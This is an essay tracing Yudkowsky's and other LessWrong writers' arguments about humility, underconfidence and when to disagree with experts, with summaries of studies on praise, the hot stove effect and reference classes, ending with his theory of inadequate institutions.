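Aumann's theorem concerns what to do when somebody disagrees with you. In the same years, Yudkowsky also wrote essays about self-doubt in general, whether or not anyone has disagreed. He argued that such doubt is useful only if it changes what people do, and by 2009 he was warning his readers that they doubted themselves too much.

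### Humility that changes what people do

In *The Proper Use of Humility* (2006), Yudkowsky wrote, "To be humble is to take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors". He compared two students taking a mathematics test. One double-checks the answers, while the other says that checking can never make anyone certain and so doesn't check at all. Both admit that they are fallible, but only the first is likely to get a better mark as a result. An engineer who builds a fail-safe into a machine, despite being sure it will work, is humble in the same useful way as the first student.

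He thought people confused this with social modesty, which is about knowing one's place in a group. When someone suggests that the second student study harder, he replies that it wouldn't help because he isn't one of the smart kids. A person alone in a spacesuit, light years from Earth, would have no social rank but would still be wise to check their calculations.

Yudkowsky also complained that "you can't be sure" applies equally to every claim, so people can save it for the claims they dislike. A creationist can use it against evolution, and someone buying a lottery ticket can use it against a friend who says the ticket will lose. He suggested asking whether acting on a humble-sounding thought makes you stronger or weaker. An engineer who worries that nothing is certain can strengthen a bridge by adding a few cables, or can shrug and leave it as it is.

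This question is easy to answer about a bridge but harder about a disagreement with experts. Deferring to them is also a specific action people take in anticipation of their own errors, and it is often effective and takes little effort. Yudkowsky's argument counts against people who confess that they might be wrong and then carry on as before, but not against someone who asks what the specialists think and changes their answer.

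In March 2007 Yudkowsky gave this attitude a Japanese name, in *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want to Become Stronger)*. He contrasted it with a litany that Orthodox Jews recite on Yom Kippur. The litany lists sins alphabetically, and worshippers strike themselves over the heart at each one, even if they did not commit it that year. It does not end with a promise to do better next year. Yudkowsky heard something similar from people who kept saying that everyone is biased and overconfident, and he wanted to know how they planned to become less so.

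He also thought that taking pride in confessing a flaw does harm, because people who do so will resent anyone who proposes to correct it. He told a joke about a rabbi and a cantor who cry out in turn that they are nothing before God. When the janitor does the same, the rabbi whispers to the cantor, "Look who thinks he's nothing."

*Tsuyoku vs. the Egalitarian Instinct*, which Yudkowsky posted on 28 March 2007, is about the shame of doing better than other people. In most hunter-gatherer groups, he wrote, a hunter who brings home a spectacular kill plays it down to avoid envy. People who start below average can improve for a while without pulling ahead of anyone, but if they are ashamed to do better than others, they will stop when they reach the middle. He accepted that it might be wise to play down a success in public, as long as you privately go on aiming higher.

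Yudkowsky's argument supports wanting to judge a question better than the experts do. A person can want this without believing that they already judge it better, and can still defer to the experts for now.

### Setting out to succeed

Yudkowsky's *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, one of two essays from October 2008 about problems that look too hard, distinguishes a desperate effort from an extraordinary one. A desperate effort means doing the usual thing with all your strength, while an extraordinary effort means doing something nobody taught you to do. Desperate effort lets almost anyone lift more than usual for thirty seconds, but it doesn't let anyone lift a truck. His example was Friendly AI, his name for advanced AI that would be reliably good for humanity. People told him the work was futile because corporations or armies would build the first AIs. He replied that if he believed that,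 he would look for a way to change the outcome. Others told him to get a doctorate and publish papers on ordinary subjects first, which he thought would take at least ten years.

Yudkowsky warned that extraordinary efforts are more dangerous than desperate ones. Someone making a desperate effort to lift a weight may tear a muscle, but a creative plan that goes wrong can hurt bystanders. He advised breaking rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason. A commenter saw a conflict with his view that Friendly AI had to work the first time, and asked whether it would be better to go slowly and carefully. Another commenter replied that someone who would lose a leg if they slipped once with a sword should practise with a foam one until they were a master.

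In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky argued that people usually call a problem impossible because they can't see how to solve it, not because anyone has proved that it can't be solved. The problem may look different after a year or five of study. He also distinguished setting out to solve a problem from setting out to try. People who only want to have tried can brainstorm for five minutes, reject all their ideas and give up with a clear conscience.

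He told readers not to raise their estimate of the chance of success at all, and to keep in mind the reasons for expecting failure, because people who forget those reasons will settle for a false solution. The idea that effort need not depend on the estimated chance of success is probably the most useful one in the 2008 essays. A person can think a project has a 5% chance of success and still work on it as hard as they can.

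But Yudkowsky then wrote that he did not know what probability to give to anybody building a Friendly AI, and that people might be justified in refusing to use probabilities for problems like this. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his advice. People need at least a rough idea of their chances to choose which very hard problem to work on. If they never give a number, they will also find it much harder to discover that they were overconfident.

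### The 2009 essay

Yudkowsky posted *The Sin of Underconfidence* on LessWrong on 20 April 2009. He called underconfidence, a term he used broadly, one of three great faults that rationalists are especially prone to. In his account, it starts when people learn about a bias. They know they are probably overconfident but not by how much, so they lower their opinion of themselves a little, wonder whether that was enough, and lower it again. They may end up further from the truth than if they had done nothing.

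Shame also pushes people toward underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but other people penalize overconfidence more. Someone who attempts too much and fails in public looks proud and may be humiliated, while someone who turns out to be better than they thought is pleasantly surprised, and others like their earlier modesty. So people who don't know which error they are making will tend to guess low.

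Underconfident people pass up things they could have done. Yudkowsky thought they often did this without deciding to give up. Whenever they consider something new, they ask themselves a dozen questions about their ability, leave them unanswered, and gradually slow down. In 2017 he called a related pattern "anxious underconfidence".

His main advice was to treat a belief about your own ability as a hypothesis and test it. He had once thought he could win a persuasion game called the AI-Box Experiment, though the idea seemed doubtful and even arrogant. He won twice, for $10 and $20. He then played three more times for thousands of dollars, winning the first game and losing the next two. In 2009 he wrote that this had shown him the limit of his ability at the time, so he did not need to argue himself into a higher or lower opinion of it.

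Three games can't show that much. A player who wins 10% of such games would win exactly one out of three 24% of the time, and a player who wins 70% would do so 19% of the time. Yudkowsky explained in 2008 that he stopped because the losses had ruined two days for him and he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. His reasons are understandable, but he stopped testing himself just after his worst results.

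He had better evidence from school. While practising for a mathematics test, he noticed that his scores were falling, and he saw from the answer sheets that he had been erasing correct answers. He decided to trust his first instinct, and his next score was higher than his starting score. He added that he had needed the practice tests to learn this. Another student might have found that their first answers were usually wrong.

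Yudkowsky returned to his question from 2006 and asked whether a habit of doubt makes a person stronger or weaker. He thought people were probably getting stronger if they took more precautions, asked friends for advice, worked up gradually to big things, and still failed sometimes but less often than before. If they never failed, avoided challenges and felt hopeless, they were probably getting weaker. He advised readers to look for challenges that might humiliate them but could not kill them.

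Yudkowsky wrote that underconfidence seemed quite common among the aspiring rationalists he met, though less so among those who had become famous. He gave no figures. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky's own history showed little sign of underconfidence, and a longer criticism of his opinion of himself appeared on LessWrong in 2010.

### The debate he did not want to prepare for

Yudkowsky read that a religious believer had badly beaten the atheist writer Christopher Hitchens in a debate. He asked the video discussion site Bloggingheads to arrange for him to debate the man, and decided not to watch any of the man's earlier debates. He wanted to know whether he could cope with almost anything unprepared, and was willing to be humiliated in public to find out.

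Commenters worked out that the opponent was William Lane Craig, a philosopher and experienced debater, and several urged Yudkowsky to prepare. One asked what he would think of a musician who performed in public without looking at the piece first. Others said he was risking more than his own pride, because the audience would see his loss as a defeat for atheism. Yudkowsky replied that he expected to do more for atheism in the future, and that how well he did might depend on this test of his calibration.

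One commenter offered Yudkowsky a safer test, in which a group of readers would prepare arguments together and he would have to answer each one immediately. Yudkowsky thought this sounded interesting, but wrote that he had been moved mainly by learning that Richard Carrier, another atheist, had also lost to Craig. He had assumed that Hitchens was just having a bad day, and now thought that debating Craig might test him even if he prepared. According to a later comment, Craig turned the debate down.

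The commenters were right that the private version was better, because it would have told Yudkowsky most of what he wanted to know without involving anyone else's cause. Losing to Craig unprepared also would not have shown whether he could win with preparation, which was the more useful question. Yudkowsky had said that when you have to win, you should make everything as easy as possible, but he seems to have been slow to see that other people might think he had to win this time.

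### The psychology behind the essay

Yudkowsky wrote that when people learn about a bias, overcorrection is "not unheard of as an experimental result", but he named no experiment. When a commenter asked for data on underconfidence, he replied that he was away from his books but believed there were some experiments on overcorrection in *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of research papers. Another commenter listed several studies, including one by Moore and Healy, but that study does not show that warnings about overconfidence make people underrate themselves.

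The evidence Yudkowsky had collected in 2006 suggests the opposite, because the people whom Alpert and Raiffa warned about their narrow ranges corrected too little. Readers who spend years studying bias may behave differently from people in a single experiment, but Yudkowsky offered only his impression of those he had met as evidence.

People also find it hard to recognize when they themselves have overcorrected. When someone asked for examples, a commenter said his first, very low estimate of the probability that Amanda Knox, an American student on trial in Italy, was guilty of murder had been right. He said he had raised it only because a few harsh comments made him feel insecure. Another commenter answered that the estimate had been ten times lower than anybody else's and had persuaded nobody, so he had more likely been overconfident at first and was overconfident again now. Italy's highest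 court cleared Knox in 2015, which supports the first commenter's view of the case, but a single verdict cannot show whether his estimate should have been so low.

Yudkowsky also mentioned the idea that clever people avoid hard problems because they define themselves by their intelligence and not by their effort. This idea comes from work such as Mueller and Dweck's *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998). In the first of its six studies, 128 children aged 10 to 12 solved a set of puzzles, and the experimenters told all of them that they had done very well. They also told some that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard, and told the rest nothing more. The experimenters then gave the children a harder set and told all of them that they had done a lot worse. The last set was as easy as the first.

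Mueller and Dweck reported that after this failure, the children praised for intelligence enjoyed the puzzles less, were less willing to persist and solved fewer of them than the children praised for effort. According to Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching “Growth Mindsets” to Motivate Students*, the children praised for effort were also far more likely to choose a harder puzzle next.

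Later researchers had trouble repeating these results. Li and Bates, in *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, tested 624 Chinese children in three studies and concluded that praise for intelligence did not harm performance. In their first study, which closely followed the original, the children praised for effort did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about 1.3 in the original. The smaller difference could easily have been due to chance. The kind of praise also made no clear difference to whether children wanted problems they would learn from or problems they could do well on, which is the result that matters most for Yudkowsky's point. The study was large enough that its results make an effect of the original size very unlikely, but it could have missed a small one.

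Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, found something closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Among 103 children, the ones they praised for ability did more self-handicapping, claiming or creating an obstacle that can serve as an excuse for failure. But while the children Mueller and Dweck praised for ability had tended to blame their failure on low ability, these children tended to blame something else.

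Attempts to teach students that ability can grow have had small effects at best. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* (2023) describes two reviews of such programmes. One found no effect on school performance after allowing for the quality of the studies. The other found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations in the groups that researchers had expected to benefit most, when schools ran the programme as intended, and 0.04 in other students. Yudkowsky's argument depends little on the research behind these programmes, which he doubted because he disliked the habit of congratulating yourself for having tried.

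### Does underconfidence correct itself less?

The most important argument in the 2009 essay is a single sentence in which Yudkowsky calls underconfidence a "stopping mistake", an error that keeps people from getting the experience that would correct it.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and success pays $10, so trying is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above 10%. Anna would succeed 30% of the time but believes her chance is 5%. She never tries, so she misses an average gain of $2 at every opportunity and gets no evidence that her estimate is too low. Ben would succeed 5% of the time but believes his chance is 20%. He tries and loses an average of $0.50 each time, but his repeated failures give him reason to lower his estimate.

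How quickly Ben learns depends on how firmly he holds his belief. Suppose he holds it as firmly as if he had seen one success in five attempts. If he then fails six times in a row, his estimate drops to one in eleven, about 9%, and he stops. There is a 74% chance that his first six attempts all fail, so he will probably discover his mistake at a cost of 6, while Anna may never discover hers.

The same process can make well-calibrated people underconfident. Suppose Clara's chance of success on each attempt is 20%, and she correctly believes this with the same firmness as Ben. There is a 26% chance that she will fail six times in a row, lower her estimate to 9% and stop. Her estimate will then be too low, and she will make no further attempts that could correct it.

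Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which jumped on a hot stove once and never jumped on any stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March showed that people and organizations that learn by repeating what has worked become biased against risky or new options. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but it also makes people persist longer with bad options. So "keep trying" is good advice for Clara and bad advice for Ben, and at first neither can be sure which situation they are in.

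Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, looked for the effect in an experiment with 42 Japanese students. Each student chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. The students chose the better button only 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by other researchers. Three students chose it only once, and two never did. Some of them may have preferred a certain 3 points. Earlier studies also reached different conclusions about how strong the hot stove effect is.

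The effect can occur even when people keep trying an option but try it less after poor results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is above zero but only once more if it is below. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more lower the estimate to about 0.17 on average. If they average −1, one more raises it only to about −0.67 on average. The final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero, although they all calculate their averages correctly. Even among perfect Bayesians, whose estimates are right on average, most end up with estimates that are too low.

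This supports Yudkowsky's claim well, but only under certain conditions. Denrell found that the bias fades as people gain experience, and that it reverses if they try an option more when it looks bad. A student who practises most in the subjects that seem to be going worst would tend to overrate them. Underconfidence also corrects itself as long as people keep trying. If Anna had put her chance of success at 15% instead of 5%, she would have made attempts and found that she succeeded more often than she expected.

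The argument also doesn't apply to underconfidence in the strict sense. Someone who is 60% confident in claims that turn out true 80% of the time will find this out by keeping a record, because the claims turn out true or false whatever the person does. Fujikawa notes that researchers can likewise control the hot stove effect by showing people what the other option would have paid. Anna could learn a lot from watching people with similar skills try.

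A commenter on the 2009 essay used dice to explain why it can be worth trying something that will probably fail. One die has three green sides, and another probably has two but has a 10% chance of having four. If you want green, the first die is the better choice for a single roll, but with a thousand rolls you should try the second for a while. Thirty rolls of the second die would give you about five fewer greens than the first if it is the worse die, while using it for all thousand would give you about 167 more if it is the better one. A low estimate of your chances is therefore a weaker reason not to try when the opportunity will come up often.

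If you get only one attempt, what you learn from it may come too late to use. Experience can also make overconfidence worse when failure is ruinous. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of death, about half the people who set out to make 35 attempts will die, and the survivors, with their perfect records, will be tempted to think the risk was small. Yudkowsky excluded challenges that could kill you for this sort of reason. A commenter added that leading mountaineers do test themselves on such challenges, but try to turn back just before the point where they could no longer recover. Building the first very powerful AI might be both unrepeatable and ruinous, so the argument gives no reason to lean toward confidence there.

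Overconfidence can also stop people from checking for mistakes. A student who is sure of every answer doesn't recheck the test, and neither does one who says that nobody can be certain. Someone who is too sure that the experts are wrong may stop reading them, and if the dispute is about something decades away, no series of failures will reveal the mistake in the meantime.

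## Proposed rules for when to disagree with experts, 2009 to 2016

Someone who disagrees with experts about events decades away won't find out for decades who was right. From 2009, writers on LessWrong looked for rules such a person could use to decide in advance when to trust their own judgement. Most of these rules were more selective than Finney's majoritarianism, but all of them still required the user to decide, at some point, whose judgement was reliable.

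### Judging dissenters by their other opinions

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky suggested judging dissenters by their answers to other questions. He guessed that anyone who holds one unpopular view is more likely than average to hold others. A person who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center, for example, is probably more likely to believe in homeopathy. He hoped to find a smaller group among these contrarians who dissent because they have thought carefully, and who are usually right. He thought the majority was badly wrong about religion, diet and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them), so he didn't want to settle for majority opinion.

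He proposed surveying ten thousand educated people on many uncertain questions, along with a few disputed questions whose answers he considered certain, which he called anchors. The views of those who got the anchors right would suggest where to look for neglected truths. His three anchors were that God does not exist, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct (wavefunctions never collapse, and every possible outcome happens), and that there could not be "zombies" physically identical to humans but without consciousness. If people who agreed with all three were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more deeply.

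Suppose 20% of dissenters are reliable, and 80% of reliable dissenters accept many-worlds but only 40% of unreliable ones do. Learning that a dissenter accepts many-worlds then raises the chance that she is reliable from 20% to 33%. But if Yudkowsky chose a bad anchor, and the 80% and 40% are swapped, accepting many-worlds lowers the chance to 11%. People can choose good anchors only if they already have the skill that the method is meant to detect.

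Several commenters saw this circularity. One asked how anyone who couldn't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds when many people who could follow it disagreed. Another, who had studied the interpretations of quantum theory for years, said Yudkowsky had considered only whether wavefunctions collapse and had overlooked other options. A third pointed out that people who copied their opinions from Yudkowsky would look in the survey like independent thinkers who happened to agree.

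Yudkowsky preferred to examine a dissenter's arguments. He also took notice when dissenters said that a field had ignored its own experimental evidence for decades, though he could not say this about AI. His examples included the journalist Gary Taubes on diet and Eric Falkenstein on whether riskier investments earn more. According to a later comment, Falkenstein wrote in 2016 that he had become a Christian and did not believe in evolution by natural selection. Falkenstein thus showed one of Yudkowsky's signs of a good dissenter but lacked another, though one case cannot refute a statistical method.

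One commenter proposed using predictions about the coming year as anchors, so that events would show who was right. Another replied that if Americans had made predictions in 2000 about the next eight years, the best score might have gone to a pessimist who expected Al Gore to wreck the country. Asking about many unrelated subjects, as forecasting tournaments later did, would reduce this problem. Somebody would still have to decide whether skill at one-year predictions carries over to the disputed question.

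One commenter suggested becoming an expert in one subject and trusting people who are right about it. The commenter gave the example of Bertrand Russell, who lost respect for Hegel's philosophy after reading what Hegel wrote about mathematics. Another commenter checked and reported that Hegel had attacked the view of calculus that Russell attributed to him.

### What to compare an unprecedented event with

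A LessWrong member called taw wanted people to rely instead on the outside view, which judges a claim by looking at a set of past cases, called a reference class. In 2010, following up an earlier post called *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw argued that even a roughly chosen reference class is more reliable than reasoning about the details. Taw grouped cryonics with other promises of very long or eternal life, which in taw's view had always failed. Taw grouped superhuman AI with beliefs in nearly all-powerful beings, and the "singularity", a transformation of the world by such AI, with prophecies of a new world. By this standard, all three deserved almost no credence.

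The difficulty with this is that any event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had described the problem in 1949, in a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014). Commenters replied to taw that cryonics also belongs with resuscitation and heart transplants, which save people earlier doctors would have given up for dead. Farming and the Industrial Revolution did bring new worlds. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which have always turned out false, and called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

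Averaging over several classes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one class gives cryonics a 0.1% chance of working and another gives it 20%. Putting 90% of the weight on the first class gives about 2%, while putting 90% on the second gives about 18%. Nearly all of the difference comes from a judgement about which comparison is better, which can't be derived from the past cases. A commenter on taw's earlier post recommended using only the cases that fall into all the proposed classes. This works well for a common event such as a house sale, but cryonics may be the only thing that is both a promise of very long life and a way of preserving bodies for future medicine.

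Yudkowsky accepted the outside view when a dozen past cases resembled the new one about as closely as they resembled each other. It works for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, and it would have helped the students who were late with their theses. He did not think it was similarly reliable for predicting technology twenty years ahead. This limit is sensible, but it is also convenient for anyone with unusual views about unprecedented events. Taw could fairly reply that detailed reasoning about such events has no good record either.

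### Yudkowsky's estimate of his own importance

In August 2010 another member, multifoliaterose, applied a similar test to Yudkowsky. The critic agreed with Yudkowsky that people can doubt themselves too much, and had personally made that mistake. But the critic thought Yudkowsky had given readers bad advice by telling them to take no pride in admitting their flaws. The critic argued that people interpret evidence in ways that flatter them, so they will avoid doubting themselves unless they feel good about it.

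The critic then proposed a rule that no one, however talented, has good reason to think they are the most important person in history unless they have already visibly changed humanity's fate. The critic thought Yudkowsky seemed to believe something close to this about himself, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky had also expressed doubts about his own ability.

Yudkowsky thought people should examine the factual claims behind a conclusion rather than rule it out because of what it would suggest about the psychology of the person who reached it. As another commenter put it, nobody would think it strange for the leader of an asteroid deflection project to talk about saving the world. The question was whether Yudkowsky was right about AI.

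In the discussion, the critic of overconfidence put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. This was probably overconfident too, and a commenter showed why such a figure is hard to justify. Suppose you are 90% sure of the reasoning that gives one in a billion, but think there is a 10% chance that the right figure is one in ten thousand. Your overall estimate should then be about one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times higher.

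The critic's rule is still a good starting point, because nearly everyone who has believed such a thing about themselves has been wrong. But it doesn't work as a prohibition, because someone who was right would have to finish the work before believing it. To depart from the rule sooner, people have to judge both the claims and the person making them.

One commenter worried less about Yudkowsky's confidence than about his institute's isolation from universities and outside experts. Others replied that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was a partner in LessWrong, and that its director, Nick Bostrom, had invited Yudkowsky to write two chapters of a book on global risks. This was outside support, but Bostrom already shared many of Yudkowsky's concerns, so approval from sceptical AI researchers would have been stronger evidence. In 2014 the critic added a note regretting the post's negative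 tone and saying its criticisms no longer applied to the institute.

### Ignoring convincing arguments

Yudkowsky's usual answer to his critics was to look at the arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013), a doctor and blogger, argued that many people should not do this. A friend of his in business complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

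When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped switching sides after he read other cranks. They were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

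Alexander's rule is that people who find false arguments as convincing as true ones should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and keep their previous belief. Suppose a strange theory has a 1% chance of being true. If a reader is convinced by 90% of the arguments for true theories and 90% of the arguments for false ones, being convinced leaves the chance at 1%. If she is convinced by only 10% of the arguments for false theories, the chance rises to about 8%. Alexander's reading of rival cranks was a rough way to measure how often false theories convinced him, and anyone can copy it. Someone who finds five incompatible theories convincing knows that at least four of them are false.

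The rule protects people from swindlers, but it also makes them less likely to change their existing beliefs, whatever those are. Alexander noted that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He was also glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness. He thought they were more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they could discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

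He had trouble with his own rule when he read Taubes's *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, which argues that the medical establishment has been badly wrong about diet. He found the book terrifying because he had no good way to tell whether Taubes was another Velikovsky. His rule was to trust the establishment when he couldn't judge the arguments, but Taubes disputed the establishment's reliability.

A commenter called celandine13 thought Alexander had given up too easily. When she came across a strange but interesting claim, she read Wikipedia and one scholarly paper. If she was still unsure, she read more papers and asked experts she knew. Even outside her field, she could check the arithmetic and see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax.

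Chris Hallquist, who also wrote for LessWrong, said that in his experience of debates such as the one over creationism, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander answered that creationism was a special case, because evolution was so likely to begin with that he had never been at risk of believing the other side, and because experts had rebutted creationist arguments point by point. Historians rarely do this for fringe history. The disagreement is partly about how well different people can judge arguments, and they cannot tell this from how sure they feel.

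### Elite common sense as a prior

The most developed rule came from Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the effective altruism movement, in *Common sense as a prior* (August 2013). He recommended believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. His method was to find out what such people think now, work out what information and analysis you can add, estimate what they would then believe, and adopt that view.

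Beckstead called the combined standards of these people "elite common sense". He wanted to choose them by signs that many people would accept, such as academic achievement or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggested the top 10% of people with an education equivalent to the Ivy League. Such people would usually defer to physicists about physics but give less weight to philosophers about philosophy.

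Unlike Finney, Beckstead let people disagree with prevailing opinion if their reasons would persuade the elite. He advised testing this by trying to convince a range of impressive people, and distinguished convincing them from beating them in an argument. The world's cleverest creationist could easily beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that people on either side could out-argue him.

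He also gave more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. For example, villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes and then feeding the child the liver. Their explanation of the treatment was bad, but the treatment worked because liver is rich in vitamin A, which cures the condition.

Wei Dai, a programmer who had worked on cryptography, raised a harder case. The companies behind Blu-ray discs paid several million dollars for a copy-protection system, and an analyst said it would take ten years to crack. Someone cracked it within about a month of the first protected discs' release. Wei Dai believed that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but that the consultants had no reason to tell their clients. He suggested treating elite opinion as evidence and asking, "If the system were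 easy to break, would these consultants tell me?" He admitted that this makes it tempting to explain away any opinion you dislike.

Beckstead replied that his rule would have given the executives the wrong answer, but that they may have had no better one. If they had known what the cryptographers thought, they should have deferred to them. Yudkowsky would have asked Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, or found another through family and friends. He worried that people would choose their elite after seeing which group had been right. It seemed natural to him to find out which physicists accepted many-worlds and ask them about Friendly AI, but he realized others would call this picking gullible physicists. He thought the honest form of the rule was to take your best guess at whom to trust. Beckstead answered that people should choose widely accepted signs of trustworthiness in advance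 and stick to them. This makes cheating harder, but it doesn't settle which signs to choose.

Beckstead thought his rule was weakest where being right would bring large gains, being wrong would do little harm, and the answer would come soon, as with some new businesses. It also worked badly for religion and politics, because few people try hard to be accurate about them. He argued that the rule did not require belief in God, partly because only 7% of the US National Academy of Sciences members who answered a 1998 survey said they believed. He admitted that his reasons felt "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses".

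### Whether rationalists are better judges

In the discussion of Beckstead's post, Yudkowsky said he would happily start from an elite credence of about 40% that quantum mechanics describes a single world, and then lower it to under 1% because of the arguments. That change requires evidence of at least 66 to 1. A commenter asked how the arguments could be so strong when great physicists had failed to agree after decades of thought. Yudkowsky replied mainly that single-world theories do not work, and added that great physicists can be poor at weighing theories. He denied that his view required him to be vastly more rational than they were.

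Another commenter thought it quite feasible to become more rational than most leading physicists, because physicists rarely studied how to reason well outside their work. The first commenter doubted this. He had worked on a mathematical analogy for six months and shown it to several mathematicians before Don Zagier, one of the best in the world, found a crucial weakness in about fifteen minutes. He thought people that able might reach the right answer without any training in rationality.

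Beckstead had warned that the LessWrong and effective altruism communities probably attracted people with the same blind spots. He did not think that elites, even if they knew more about these communities, would take them seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their unusual views. In "Self-Congratulatory Rationalism" (2014), Hallquist criticized the rationalist community's belief that it was more rational than others. Anyone who holds that belief can get around every rule in this dispute by counting rationalists as the reliable dissenters, the relevant reference class or the elite.

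Hallquist returned to the subject in 2015, accepting many-worlds as a reasonable position but complaining that Yudkowsky had not encouraged readers to investigate the alternatives. In his reply, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Alexander pointed out that some experts, including the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, were just as confident as Yudkowsky. Alexander allowed that the same confidence might be appropriate in an Oxford professor but not in a self-taught amateur, and left the question open. Deutsch's support shows that Yudkowsky's view was not a crank's, but it does little to justify near-certainty, because other experts disagree with Deutsch.

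Alexander defended the community more broadly in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017). He said critics who accuse rationalists of thinking themselves perfectly rational have it backwards, because rationalists hear this criticism constantly and overreact to it. That may be true, but by Yudkowsky's 2006 standard, admitting a fault is worth little unless people do something about it. In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander praised Yudkowsky's work on prediction and on how to change one's mind, but reported that many rationalists felt they had made less progress in the art of rationality than in AI alignment or effective altruism.

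## Yudkowsky's theory of where institutions fail, 2017

To apply the rules that writers proposed on LessWrong, people had to judge other people, by deciding which dissenters were reliable or whose opinions counted as elite. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) suggested looking first at what an institution rewards people for doing. Economists already had a good explanation of why amateurs can't beat the stock market, and he tried to extend it to medicine, science and government. He attacked modesty directly in the book's later chapters, but the theory in the earlier ones doesn't depend on that attack.

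### From the $20 bill to the housing bubble

In an old joke, one economist points out a $20 bill on the pavement, and another says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky asked twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill in the street. Five had, one of them twice, so it makes sense to bend down for a bill on a quiet street. But if a bill has been lying for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station, it is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people who want money have walked past it.

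The shares of large companies are like that station floor. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates to look for mistakes in share prices and pay them far more if they find any. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can buy it, which pushes up the price and removes the mistake.

A price is efficient relative to you if you can't predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0. The share is more likely to rise than to fall, but you can't expect to profit from buying it. An efficient price may still turn out to be badly wrong, as long as you couldn't have known in which direction.

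Houses are different because investors cannot easily bet against them. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, ideally for less. Nobody can do this with a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 foolish buyers who think prices can only go up, and 10,000 shrewd fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. The managers can refuse to buy, but the foolish buyers still outnumber the houses two to one and bid up the prices. The market is inefficient, because the managers can predict that prices will fall, but they cannot exploit that prediction for profit.

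If a house were underpriced, any of the managers could buy it. So buyers in this town should expect many overpriced houses and few bargains. A family that just wants somewhere to live can still benefit from thinking for itself, by renting until prices fall. This analysis is more useful than a general claim that markets are reliable or unreliable, because it predicts which pricing errors will last.

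But Yudkowsky stipulates that the managers are right, and real bubbles are harder to recognize in advance. The Economist boasted of having foreseen the housing bubble of the 2000s. Scott Sumner, an American economist and blogger, checked the predictions it made in 2003 and found that almost all had been wrong.

Two markets can price the same event differently without offering an easy profit. During the 2016 US presidential election, one betting site gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning and another gave her 80%. In principle, someone could have bet on Clinton at 60 cents on the first site and on Donald Trump at 20 cents on the second, and collected a dollar whoever won. But the first site charged fees and limited each bet to $850, and US residents could not legally use the second. After fees and taxes, Yudkowsky expected to make little more than $30 from betting on Clinton at the lower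 price. Without these obstacles, other bettors would already have closed the gap in prices.

A system is adequate at a task if it has already taken the cheap opportunities to do it, so adequacy depends on what price counts as cheap. A health system might have missed no obvious chance to save lives for $10 each, but many chances to save them for $1,000 each. It would then be adequate at $10 per life but not at $1,000.

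Efficient prices can exist alongside inadequate institutions. If a central bank's bad policy is holding down companies' profits, investors who know this will pay less for the companies' shares, which makes the share prices efficient but doesn't fix the policy.

An inadequate system can also be hard to exploit. Suppose researchers will take on any project that brings them two citations per day of work, and funders will support anything that brings them enough prestige per dollar, which Yudkowsky measures in "microHawkings". A project that would save many lives but bring little prestige and few citations won't happen, so the system is inadequate at saving lives. Yet a newcomer can't build a career on such projects, because the jobs and grants go to people who compete for citations and prestige. Yudkowsky calls it the "Free Energy Fallacy" to think you can take over a system just by being better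 at what it is supposed to do.

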